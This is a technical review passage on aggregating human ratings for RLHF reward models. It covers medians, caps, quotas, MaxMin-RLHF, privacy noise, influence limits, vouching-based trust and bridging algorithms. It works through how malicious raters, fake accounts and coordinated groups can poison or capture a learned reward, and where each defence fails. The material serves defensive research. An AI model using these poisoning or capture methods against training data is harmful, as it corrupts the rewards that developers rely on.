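The paper's figure for the shift in average ratings is also too high, because 13 points is the difference between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by about half as much.

The less consistent raters judged requests to be less harmful on average, so filtering them out makes the combined judgement stricter. The filter would exclude many of the more permissive raters, but not a recognisable social group, because demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

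The analysis's measure of inconsistency makes this worse. It compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests at many levels of harm, so careful ratings will vary a lot within a theme. Someone who separates a harmless question about self-harm from a dangerous one can therefore look inconsistent, while someone who rates everything on the theme 90 will look perfectly consistent.

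Repeating a question is a fairer test, because a sincere dissenter gives the same unusual answer twice. In another dataset, one rater scored an identical greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This test also has limits, since careful raters can be unsure about hard questions.

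### Protecting a minority from loud individuals

Caps can also protect minorities. If one of the sixty raters who scored the answer 0 scores it +200 instead, the mean rises from −2 to 0, and one person has cancelled the objections of forty. Clipping scores to between −5 and 5 keeps the mean at −1.95 and doesn't change the forty's scores, which are already within that range. Clipping to between −1 and 1 also limits the extreme rater's influence, but it shrinks the forty's scores too, leaving a mean of only −0.39.

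The protection therefore has little downside if the developer knows how widely sincere raters differ. A range based mainly on the majority's past scores will probably be too narrow for the minority.

A quota on labels per rater helps a minority whose members supply fewer labels than other raters. If sixty raters supply 200 labels each and a minority of forty supply 50 each, the minority provides 14% of the pooled labels. A quota of 50 raises that to 40%, which matches their share of the raters. If the minority's members supply more labels than other raters, the same quota reduces their share.

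A rule can also give objections more weight than approval. Tournesol's regularised 20th percentile, without its adjustment for uncertainty, would score the sixty–forty answer −2.5, which is below the mean. If the forty had given +5 instead of −5, the score would be 0. The rule therefore protects a minority from a harmful answer but does nothing to promote an answer that would help only a minority.

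### Caps within groups

Another remedy is to apply the cap inside each group and then combine the groups. In the example, the group medians are 0 and −5, and their average, weighted by group size, is −2. A few extreme individuals can't move either median far, yet the result still reflects how strongly the forty feel.

Small groups are easier to take over. In a group of four, two bad raters can move the median anywhere. A group with 4% of the weight can still shift the overall average if its score is extreme enough, so the developer needs to limit the groups' scores as well.

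The harder problem is deciding who belongs to which group. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers should state whose judgements define success. It distinguishes between whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups. A reward that represents a country well can still misrepresent a region within it.

Demographic groups may be a poor guide to who will disagree. Li and colleagues found that education, gender, politics and experience of online abuse all helped to predict harm ratings. But these traits and the psychological measures together explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% with interactions included. These figures understate how well traits predict disagreement, because much of the variation came from differences between the requests, which no trait could explain. Even so, the figures suggest that people with the same background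 often disagree.

### Raising the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) infer groups of raters from their labels. Their algorithm starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's labels. It then refits each model to its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Finally, it trains the system to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off.

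The first experiment showed why a single reward can fail a minority. GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different preferences, and one reward model learned from all of them.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even with a two-to-one majority, the reward predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss. This happened without a cap, so removing caps wouldn't solve the problem.

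Chakraborty and colleagues then compared trained systems with the starting model on three pairs of groups. For the minority, a system trained on a single reward learned from a ten-to-one mix of users won 45% to 46% of comparisons, while MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60%. The majority did at least as well under MaxMin-RLHF. However, the team had learned MaxMin-RLHF's groups from an even mix of users. A system trained on a single reward from an even mix won 52% to 54% for the same groups, so MaxMin-RLHF's advantage looks much smaller. The tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be chance.

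The clustering worked well in these tests, with 60 simulated users in two distinct groups and the number of groups set correctly in advance. Real opinions may not divide so clearly. If a developer allows for two groups when there are three, the algorithm has to merge the smallest group with another or split its members between the other two.

Maximising the lowest group reward also ignores group size. In the earlier example, it would choose the rival because the worst-off group gets −1 instead of −5. It would make the same choice if 99 raters scored the original 0 and a group of one scored it −5. Without a minimum group size, a group floor can therefore give one person a veto, which is the kind of influence a cap is meant to prevent.

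Some groups are also harder to satisfy than others. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 0.6 for one group and 0.2 for another. A policy that gives both groups a loss of 0.6 minimises the largest loss, but the second group's loss is three times as high as it needs to be. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) raises this objection to Group Robust Preference Optimization, which minimises the largest group loss. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest it could achieve would fix this, but the developer would need a reliable estimate of that minimum.

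### How a group can capture the floor

Whole groups, including the majority, can also use the kind of misreporting that Kleine Buening and colleagues found possible under MaxMin-RLHF. Suppose the sixty raters want the original answer and falsely score the rival −6. The lowest score is then −6 for the rival and −5 for the original, so the rule picks the original. The forty can respond by exaggerating too. Limiting scores to between −5 and 5 stops this escalation but leaves both answers with a lowest score of −5, so the rule no longer helps the forty.

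Taking the median within each group prevents a single member from exaggerating the group's preferences, but it doesn't prevent the whole group from exaggerating or outsiders from joining a small group. If anyone can declare membership, six new accounts can outvote a group's five original members and control its median, even if the full dataset has thousands of raters.

Research on lending shows a similar weakness. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) studies banks that train a shared credit model, where a malicious bank may try to make the model treat some groups of borrowers worse. Each bank reports a bias score $F$ from 0 (fair) to 1, and the server weights each bank's update in proportion to $\eta - F$, where $\eta$ is a constant greater than 1 so that every bank keeps some weight. With $\eta=1.01$ and scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the most biased bank gets about 11% of the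 weight, compared with a third under equal weighting.

That bank could regain its third by falsely reporting 0.2. The guarantees assume honest scores, and Trivedi and colleagues say that enforcing honesty would require proof that each bank computed its score correctly. Raters who say an answer harms them can't offer such proof. Guaranteeing every group a minimum weight is safer than letting reported dissatisfaction set the weight, because a group can't raise the minimum by exaggerating.

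### Separate rewards and reported disagreement

If the system can behave differently for different users, the developer doesn't have to combine the groups. Park and colleagues study separate rewards for individuals and for clusters of similar people. This reduces bias from other people's preferences but increases random error, because each reward is learned from less data.

Suppose a small group supplies 50 labels comparing two styles of answer, and everyone else supplies 950. The others prefer the first style 70% of the time. If the small group prefers it only 30% of the time, the first style's true score for that group is 0.85 below the second's. A pooled reward, fitted to all 1,000 labels, puts it 0.75 above, an error of 1.6, while a reward fitted only to the group's labels has a typical error of about 0.3. If the group instead prefers the first style 65% of the time, the pooled reward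 is off by only 0.22, so pooling is better.

Park and colleagues reduce random error by learning features of answers from everybody's labels and fitting only the weights on those features separately. This lets small groups benefit from other people's data, but it also lets a malicious rater affect everyone through the shared features, so the developer still needs to cap each rater's contribution to those features.

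Separate rewards don't help where one rule has to apply to everyone, such as a rule on whether the system will give instructions for making a weapon. In those cases a developer can at least report the disagreement. If sixty raters gave 0 and forty gave −5, the median is 0 and doesn't show the forty low ratings, so the developer can report the share of raters who gave each score. This also limits each rater's influence automatically, since one person out of a hundred can change any share by at most one percentage point.

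Reporting alone leaves the reward unchanged, so the developer also has to decide when disagreement should affect training. One option is to send an answer for review if at least 20% of its raters score it −3 or lower. Twenty objectors out of a hundred would then trigger a review even though the median and the 20% trimmed mean are both 0. With only three raters, one person could trigger a review, so the rule also needs a minimum number of raters.

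## What caps cost in statistical efficiency

Even when all raters are honest and share the same values, a cap makes the learned reward noisier because it discards some of the information in their labels. In the worst case, Mehestan's guarantee can require thousands of raters per answer, and strategyproofness can reduce average reward by a factor of $k$. Under ordinary conditions, a well-chosen cap may require only about 5% more raters than using no cap.

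### When every rater is honest

Statisticians compare two estimates by their variances. An estimate with twice the variance needs twice as many raters to be equally accurate. With $n$ raters whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Amemiya, in *Advanced Econometrics*, gives the median's variance in large samples as

$$\frac{1}{4\,n\,f(\mu)^2},$$

where $f(\mu)$ is again the density of scores at the centre. For normally distributed scores with $\sigma=1$, this density is about 0.40 and the variance is about $1.57/n$. The median is therefore 64% as efficient as the mean, and needs 157 raters to match the mean of 100.

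Other robust estimates lose much less efficiency. *Notes on robust statistics* (2025) gives an efficiency of 94% for a 10% trimmed mean and 95.5% for the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of scores. The table gives each estimate's variance multiplied by the number of raters, for three distributions of honest scores. Laplace scores have heavier tails than normal ones, and Cauchy scores have tails so heavy that the mean of many scores is no more reliable than a single score. The last column gives the gross error sensitivity for normal scores, which is the most influence one rater can have.

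| Estimate | Normal | Laplace | Cauchy | Gross error sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.00 | 2.00 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.06 | 1.49 | 4.77 | 1.60 |
| 20% trimmed mean | 1.14 | 1.30 | 2.87 | 1.40 |
| Huber estimator | 1.05 | 1.43 | 3.51 | 1.64 |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 1.05 | 1.33 | 3.29 | 1.77 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.00 | 2.47 | 1.25 |

The Huber estimator here limits scores to within 1.345 times a robust measure of spread. For normal scores, it limits each rater's influence but needs 5% more raters to match the mean's precision. The median lowers that limit by about a quarter but needs 49% more raters than the Huber estimator. *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015) proves that, for normal scores and a given limit on influence, a Huber estimator has the lowest variance in a broad class of bounded-influence estimators that includes the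 median.

When scores have heavy tails, the median can be more accurate than the mean. With Laplace scores, matching the median's accuracy with the mean takes twice as many raters. A milder departure from normality makes the two about equally accurate. If 90% of raters have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 10% have a standard deviation of 3, the mean and median both have a variance of about $1.8/n$, while the Huber estimator's is $1.3/n$. A moderate cap would therefore be more accurate than no cap if 10% of raters honestly used a much wider scale.

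*A Measure Of Relative Efficiency For Location Of A Single Sample* compared estimates on real scores from seven education and psychology datasets. Light trimming gave narrower confidence intervals than heavy trimming, and Huber estimators gave the narrowest.

The median does worst when raters split into two opposing groups, because few scores then lie near the centre. Suppose half of the raters have scores around −1 and half around 1, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. The density at the centre is only 0.11, and the median needs about 17 times as many raters as the mean to be equally precise.

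The regularised median adds further error by pulling the result towards its default. Suppose an answer's true score is 1, honest scores have a standard deviation of 1, and $L=0.1$. With 100 raters, the result centres on 0.89, and its average squared error is about 2.5 times the mean's. With 1,000 raters, it centres on 0.99 and the ratio is 1.7. As the number of raters grows, the ratio approaches the ordinary median's ratio of 1.57.

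### Error that more raters can't remove

Bad raters add an error that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives the median's error for normal scores as at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the share of bad raters. Recruiting more people reduces the first term, but the second stays the same if the bad share does.

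In the worst case for the median, a share $\eta$ of the raters are bad and all of them give very high scores. The median of the whole group is then the $\frac{1}{2(1-\eta)}$ quantile of the honest raters' scores.

| Share of bad raters | Shift in the median, in honest standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.013 |
| 5% | 0.066 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.06 |

With 5% bad raters, this shift exceeds the median's random error once there are more than about 360 raters. Above that number, removing bad raters helps more than adding honest ones.

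No other rule can do better than the median in the worst case. Suppose 10% of raters are bad, and the honest raters' average is either 0 or 0.28. The two sets of honest scores overlap so much that the bad raters can choose scores that make the full data look the same in both cases. Any estimate must then miss one of the two averages by at least 0.14, which is the median's shift in the table.

The error grows faster as the share of bad raters, $\eta$, approaches one half. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) proves that when $\eta$ is between one fifth and one half, the median's squared error is of order $\log\frac{1}{1-2\eta}$, and that this rate is the best possible. Random error also grows. In *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026), the effective sample size for $N$ raters is $N(1-2\eta)$, as if each bad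 rater cancelled an honest one. If 450 of 1,000 raters are bad, the full group provides about as much information as 100 honest raters.

These rates assume that honest scores are normally distributed. If the developer knows only that honest scores have limited variance, the unavoidable error is of order $\sqrt\eta$, which for 1% bad raters is 0.1 instead of 0.01. The error is larger because honest raters can then give extreme scores. If 1% of honest raters give a score of 10 and the rest give 0, the honest average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. The same scores could come from 1% bad raters, so the developer can't tell whether to count the 10s.

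Trimmed means reach this $\sqrt\eta$ rate, according to work reviewed in *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (2026). A developer also doesn't need a separate method for honest extremes, because *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) proved that any estimate robust to adversarial outliers is also robust to heavy-tailed ones, provided the data points are independent and come from one distribution.

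### Rewards with many dimensions

A reward usually has many weights, and the same bad raters can push all of them at once. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that with $p$ dimensions, the smallest achievable squared error is of order

$$\max\left(\frac{p}{n},\ \eta^2\right), \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad p\,\max\left(\frac{1}{n},\ \eta^2\right)$$

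for the coordinate-wise median. The part due to bad raters need not grow with the number of dimensions, but under the coordinate-wise median it does.

For example, 1% of raters can shift each coordinate's median by 0.013 standard deviations. Over 2,000 weights, the combined shift is $\sqrt{2000}$ times as large, a distance of about 0.57. The best possible rule would keep the distance near 0.013. Kamath reports that the geometric median has the same weakness, since its error also grows like $\eta\sqrt p$.

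Tukey's median avoids error that grows with the number of dimensions by picking the point that is most central across all directions, instead of only along the coordinate axes. Computing it is NP-hard, so for decades statisticians had to choose between slow rules and rules whose error grew with dimension.

Two research teams found faster methods in 2016. One of them, which included Kamath, removed the dependence on dimension with an algorithm that repeats three steps:

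1. Find the direction in which the raters' vectors vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest raters would produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, remove the vectors that lie furthest out in that direction and start again.

This works because bad raters can't move the average far without increasing the variance. If 1% of raters are 10 standard deviations from the average in one direction, they move it by 0.1 standard deviations and roughly double the variance in that direction. For normal scores, the remaining error due to bad raters is of order $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$, regardless of the number of dimensions.

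Using the method requires knowing how much honest raters vary. Two sincere camps also produce a large variance in the direction that divides them, so the method may remove the smaller camp. It can't reduce ordinary sampling error, which is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$ standard deviations for $p$ weights and $n$ raters. With 2,000 weights and MultiPref's 227 raters, that is about 3 standard deviations even without an attack. In that case, fitting fewer weights would probably help more than a better robust rule.

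### When a label quota is cheap

A quota discards labels, but the loss is small if the discarded labels mostly repeat what a rater has already revealed. Suppose $k$ raters each give $m$ labels comparing concise answers with detailed ones, and the developer wants to estimate how often a typical rater prefers the concise answer. Each rater has a long-run rate of preferring it. These rates have variance $\sigma_b^2$ across raters, and each rater's labels have variance $\sigma_w^2$ around that rater's rate.

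One rater's average therefore has variance $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/m$. Averaging over $k$ independent raters divides this by $k$:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}.$$

More labels per rater reduce only the second term.

Both cases below have 100 raters. In the first, half of the raters choose the concise answer 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, so $\sigma_b^2=0.09$ and $\sigma_w^2=0.16$. In the second, the rates are 52% and 48%, so $\sigma_b^2=0.0004$ and $\sigma_w^2=0.2496$.

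| Labels per rater | Standard error, raters disagree a lot | Standard error, raters barely disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 3.01 points | 0.30 points |
| 50 | 3.05 points | 0.73 points |
| 5 | 3.49 points | 2.24 points |
| 1 | 5.00 points | 5.00 points |

Capping each of 100 raters at 50 labels instead of 500 discards 90% of the data. This raises the variance by only 3% when raters disagree a lot, about the same as losing three raters, but multiplies it by six when they barely disagree.

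A quota of $m$ labels per rater raises the variance by a fraction $\sigma_w^2/(m\sigma_b^2)$ compared with unlimited labels from the same raters. To keep the increase to 10% or less, the quota must be at least $10\,\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$, which is 18 labels in the first case and 6,240 in the second. A developer can estimate both variances from a pilot in which each rater judges several similar pairs.

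A quota can even make the estimate more accurate. In the earlier example, one rater supplied 5,000 labels and 100 others supplied 50 each. Suppose the prolific rater's views are as typical as anyone else's. If raters disagree a lot, pooling all 10,000 labels gives a standard error of 15.1 points, because half the labels reflect one person's opinion. A quota of 50 labels per rater lowers the error to 3.0 points. If raters barely disagree, the quota still lowers the error, from 1.1 points to 0.7.

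A quota reduces statistical efficiency least if the developer sets it before collecting labels and spends the savings on more raters. With 5,000 labels in total and strong disagreement, ten raters giving 500 each produce a standard error of 9.5 points, compared with 3.05 for 100 raters giving 50 each. Recruiting and training the extra raters costs money, though. The formula covers only one kind of comparison, and it understates the loss when a quota leaves some topics with no labels.

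### The cost of private labels

Privacy methods that randomise each label don't cap a rater, but a developer may use them alongside a cap. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, proved a lower bound on what this costs. They studied a linear Bradley–Terry reward with $d$ weights, learned from $n$ labels that each rater randomises before the developer sees them. Any method with a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ per label has an expected squared error of at least order

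$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\,n}.$$

The first term is the sampling error without privacy, and the second is the error that privacy adds. Ignoring constants, the second term is 0.3% of the first at $\varepsilon=3$, 34% at $\varepsilon=1$, and 90 times the first at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Both terms shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so enough additional labels can always offset the added error. Randomised response, with a loss function that corrects for the random flips, matches the bound up to constants.

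The loss of accuracy is much smaller if raters trust the developer with their real labels and the developer adds noise during training. Chowdhury and colleagues showed that the extra error from this privacy protection shrinks like $1/n$, while sampling error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, so the extra error is negligible in a large dataset.

The loss of efficiency can also disappear when the developer only needs to find the best answer. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) proves that the expected loss from picking the wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of labels, and that label privacy leaves the rate unchanged in large datasets. Its algorithm adds noise to the observed win rates instead of to each label. However, RLHF uses the size of reward gaps as well as the ranking of answers, so this result covers only part of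 what a developer needs.

Randomising labels before collection can also increase a manipulator's influence. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) considers attackers who change labels after the randomisation. To correct for the random flips, the developer has to magnify every label's effect, multiplying it by 2.16 at $\varepsilon=1$. A rater who skips the randomisation and submits a chosen label therefore has about twice as much influence as they would without privacy. The developer can't easily detect this, because the scheme hides what each rater originally chose.

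### The Influence Limiter

The caps described so far treat a new rater and a reliable old one alike. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes a scheme they introduced in 2007 for sites that recommend films or articles. Raters in this scheme earn influence by improving predictions.

The system predicts whether one target user will like an item, and updates the prediction each time another rater scores it. If the target later rates the item, the system can check whether each rater's update made the prediction better or worse. The Influence Limiter keeps a running credit for each rater:

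1. Each new rater starts with a credit of $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of fake identities the system must withstand and $c$ is the total damage it can accept.
2. When a rater scores an item, the system limits their update so that it can't increase the error by more than their credit.
3. When the target rates the item, the system adds any improvement to the rater's credit or subtracts any harm.

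A rater's credit never falls below zero, so the harm they do can exceed the good they've done by at most $c/n$. An attacker with $n$ identities can therefore do net damage of at most $c$. Resnick and Sami call this $(n,c)$-robustness. This guarantee holds under mild technical assumptions about the attack and, unlike the robustness of a median, doesn't require any share of the raters to be honest.

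Suppose predictions run from 0 to 1, error is the squared distance from the target's verdict, and $c=1$. The system closes a fraction of the gap between its prediction and the rater's suggestion. That fraction equals the rater's credit, up to a maximum of 1. If $n=100$, a new rater starts with a credit of 0.01. Suppose the current prediction is 0.5 for an item the target will like. The rater's approval moves the prediction only to 0.505, which lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.245 and raises the rater's credit to 0.015.

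At first, credit grows by about half with each correct rating, because a larger credit allows larger improvements. A rater who is always right gains full influence after 13 items if the prediction always starts at 0.5. With $n=10{,}000$, the starting credit is a hundred times smaller, but full influence takes only 24 items.

In general, the total information the system discards from an honest rater is at most of order $\log(n/c)$. This total doesn't keep growing as they rate more items, so the scheme discards a small share of a regular rater's work but nearly all of an occasional rater's. The average MultiPref rater supplied 184 labels, so losing 13 would matter little. Real raters are sometimes wrong, so they would take longer to gain influence.

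### Why no method can avoid the loss

Resnick and Sami (2008) proved in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* that every $(n,c)$-robust method must, in the worst case, discard information of order $\log(n/c)$ from each genuine rater. In the attack used in their proof, the fake identities guess at random.

If items are equally likely to be good or bad, a guesser gets $t$ items right in a row with probability $2^{-t}$. Among $n$ guessers, about $n/2^t$ do so by luck and look just like well-informed raters. Suppose the system then trusts them, and each does damage of about 1 before it notices. To keep the total below $c$, it has to wait until $n/2^t \le c$, which means

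$$t \ge \log_2(n/c).$$

With $c=1$, that is 7 items for 100 identities and 14 for 10,000. During this period, the system has to ignore most of what an honest rater contributes because it can't yet distinguish that rater from a lucky guesser. If the number of fake identities is unlimited, the period never ends and the system has to discard everything.

The guarantee has two gaps that matter for rewards. It limits only net damage over all items, so an attacker can build up credit on harmless items and use it to do damage on one that matters to them. A Lipschitz cap would still limit the damage on that item. The credit also reflects only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction. Resnick and Sami note that an attacker may be able to anticipate how a false rating will distort later predictions, and the scheme doesn't reduce the attacker's credit for that harm.

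### Scoring raters without a later outcome

The Influence Limiter depends on the target eventually giving a verdict. Some RLHF data has an equivalent, such as whether a program passes its tests or a forecast comes true. But when a rater prefers one poem to another, no later event shows whether they were right.

A developer could use a trusted panel's judgements as the verdict, so that raters earn influence by predicting those judgements. A sincere rater who disagreed with the panel would then never earn any influence.

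Another option is peer prediction, which scores raters against each other. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed a payment scheme in which the system uses each rater's report to forecast another rater's report, and pays the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose the second rater has a 70% chance of liking an answer if the first rater likes it, and a 40% chance if the first rater dislikes it. If the first rater likes the answer and says so, the forecast is 70% and its expected squared error is 0.21. If they falsely report disliking it, the forecast is 40% and the expected squared error rises to 0.30. Raters therefore expect to earn more by reporting honestly, as long as the other raters are honest too.

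The calculation depends on raters forming their expectations the way the system models them. A rater in a small minority who dislikes the answer but knows that 70% of other raters like it scores better by pretending to like it. Using these scores to assign influence would therefore reward minority raters for hiding their views.

Keeping separate credits for separate groups would avoid part of this problem. The Influence Limiter can target a group of users who receive the same recommendations, so raters who share a minority's tastes can earn influence over what that minority sees. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a guarantee that holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes are incompatible. But its users decide separately whom to interact with, whereas a single learned reward applies to everyone.

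## Coordinated groups and fake accounts

Caps limit each rater separately, so a group's combined influence grows with its size. Under a quota of 50 labels per rater, 100 accounts can supply 5,000 labels. Under a Lipschitz bound, which lets each account move a score by at most $L$, $F$ accounts can move it by up to $F \times L$.

### How the damage grows with the group

Suppose 20 honest raters score one answer, with scores spaced 0.1 apart from −0.95 to 0.95, and only two honest raters score a second answer, giving it −0.5 and 0.5. Both medians are 0. A group of attackers then gives each answer a score of 100.

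| Attackers | Median, 20 honest raters | Regularised median ($L=0.1$), 20 honest raters | Median, 2 honest raters | Regularised median ($L=0.1$), 2 honest raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 100 | 0.8 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 21 | 100 | 0.70 | 100 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 8.0 | 100 | 9.8 |

Taking the median score limits attackers' influence as long as honest raters outnumber them. With 20 honest raters, 19 attackers can raise the median no higher than the highest honest score, but 21 can set it to any score they choose. With two honest raters, three attackers can do the same.

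The regularised median has no such jump, because each extra attacker adds at most 0.1. The Lipschitz-robustified mean also rises gradually. With 20 honest raters, it reaches 0.72 when there are 21 attackers and 4.2 when there are 100.

Even with gradual growth, a large enough group can push the regularised median above every honest score. This takes 30 attackers on the first answer and only eight on the second.

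The table also leaves out any effect of early ratings on later ones. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, simulated a site where people tend to review items that already have high averages. One malicious reviewer gave top marks to the worst of 50 items and bottom marks to the best. These two ratings did the most damage when items started with few or no honest reviews. They also did more harm than false ratings spread over many items, because the tendency to review highly rated items depends on the differences between items' ratings. A developer who mostly collects judgements on answers that the current reward scores highly could create a similar feedback loop.

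### Trust that spreads through vouching

A developer needs some evidence that accounts belong to different people, because no rule can withstand unlimited fake identities without discarding everything honest raters contribute. Tournesol, a video-rating site, gets this evidence from email addresses and from users who vouch for one another. Hoang and colleagues designed the method, which is part of Solidago.

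An account is "pretrusted" if its owner confirms an email address at a domain where outsiders can't easily create addresses. An address at the World Health Organization would count, but one from a free email provider would not. Pretrusted users can vouch for others, who can vouch for others in turn. The system then repeatedly updates every user's trust until the values settle:

$$T_v = \min\left(1,\ p_v + 0.8\sum_{u \text{ vouches for } v}\frac{T_u}{5+n_u}\right).$$

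Here $p_v$ is 1 for a pretrusted user and 0 for anyone else, and $n_u$ is the number of people user $u$ vouches for. The 0.8 reduces trust with each step away from a pretrusted user.

The 5 in the formula has the same effect as every user giving five extra vouches to nobody. Vouching for a second person therefore lowers the first person's share only from 1/6 to 1/7, rather than halving it, so users have little reason to avoid vouching for more people.

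A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives them 0.13 of trust, and one who vouches for five people gives each of them 0.08. If each supporter vouches for five people, someone without a trusted address therefore needs 13 fully trusted supporters to reach full trust.

Limiting trust to 1 restricts how much trust a popular user can pass on to fake accounts. Without the limit, someone with 100 such supporters would have a trust of 8 and could pass on much of it.

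Hoang and colleagues proved that one user's vouches can add at most

$$\frac{0.8}{1-0.8} = 4$$

times that user's own trust to the total held by all users. The user passes on at most 80% of their trust, the people who receive it pass on at most 80% of that, and so on, and $0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + \dots$ adds up to 4. Creating more fake accounts divides this total among more of them but can't raise it above 4.

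The five unused vouches usually keep the total well below that limit. If a corrupt user and every fake account each vouch for five others, each generation receives 40% of the previous one's trust, and the total is 0.67. If each vouches for 100 others, the total is 3.2.

This protection depends on the pretrusted addresses. Somebody who controls an organisation's email system could create 1,000 addresses and get 1,000 fully trusted accounts, and the theorem would not limit their combined influence.

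### A shared allowance for untrusted users

Tournesol's users asked for untrusted people to have some say as well. The system therefore gives extra voting rights to users with little trust, up to a fixed total for each video. If the people who rated a video have a total trust of $T$, the extra votes can add up to at most

$$2 + 0.1\,T.$$

The system sets a minimum voting right and raises everyone below it to that minimum, which is chosen to use up the allowance. Nobody gets more than one vote. Private judgements have half the usual weight because outsiders can't audit them.

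Suppose all the honest raters in the table are fully trusted, the 100 attackers have no trust, and the site uses the regularised median.

| Honest raters | Allowance | Votes per attacker | Score without trust checks | Score with the allowance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 8.0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.022 | 9.8 | 0.22 |

In the second row, the attackers' 2.2 votes still outnumber the honest raters' 2, so the attackers would completely control an ordinary weighted median. The allowance limits how many votes they have, and the Lipschitz bound limits how much those votes can change the result.

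Genuine users without an approved email address or any contacts on the site lose the most. Hoang and colleagues proved that a user has some trust if and only if a chain of vouches connects them to a pretrusted user. Everybody else votes only through the allowance, however carefully they rate videos.

Genuine newcomers also share that allowance with any fake accounts. Suppose 20 trusted users and ten genuine newcomers rate a video, and the newcomers get 0.4 votes each. If 100 fake accounts join in, each newcomer's vote falls to 0.036. An attacker can therefore take away most of the newcomers' influence even if the fake accounts barely move the score. Communities with few members at recognised institutions are probably the most exposed, because they have fewer people who can start a chain of vouches.

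### Rewarding agreement between opposed camps

Trust checks do little against a group of real people. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that hiring 100 real users to interact with a social media profile costs $0.80 to $3.

A method called bridging takes into account who agrees as well as how many people do. Its best-known use is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

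Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the formula at the centre of the system. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The system predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

The terms are:

- $\mu$, the average rating across the site
- $i_u$, how generous the user is
- $f_u$, the user's position on a single axis, which usually matches political orientation
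- $f_n$, the note's position on the same axis
- $i_n$, the note's helpfulness after accounting for everything else

The system learns all these numbers together by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. X normally shows a note if $i_n$ is above 0.40.

For a single note, this means fitting a line to its ratings, with users' positions on the horizontal axis. The slope is $f_n$, and the line's height at the centre determines $i_n$. Suppose one camp is at −0.5 and the other at 0.5, $\mu+i_u$ is 0.2 for everyone, and there are no penalties.

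| Rated helpful by the left camp | Rated helpful by the right camp | Height at the centre | Score $i_n$ | Shown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| 80% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 20% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |

The number of people in each camp does not affect the score. If 1,000 people on the right rate the note in the first row helpful and 50 on the left rate it unhelpful, 95% of raters support it, but its score is still 0.3. Recruiting another 1,000 supporters on the right would not change the score. A majority vote, a mean or a median would all favour the larger camp.

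The drawback is that each camp can veto a note. The second and third rows differ only in that most of the left camp has turned against the note, which is enough to hide it. In the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues used, 88% of about 1.85 million notes had the status "needs more ratings". Some of these were probably poor or had few raters, but a reward built this way would also give low scores to good answers on divisive subjects.

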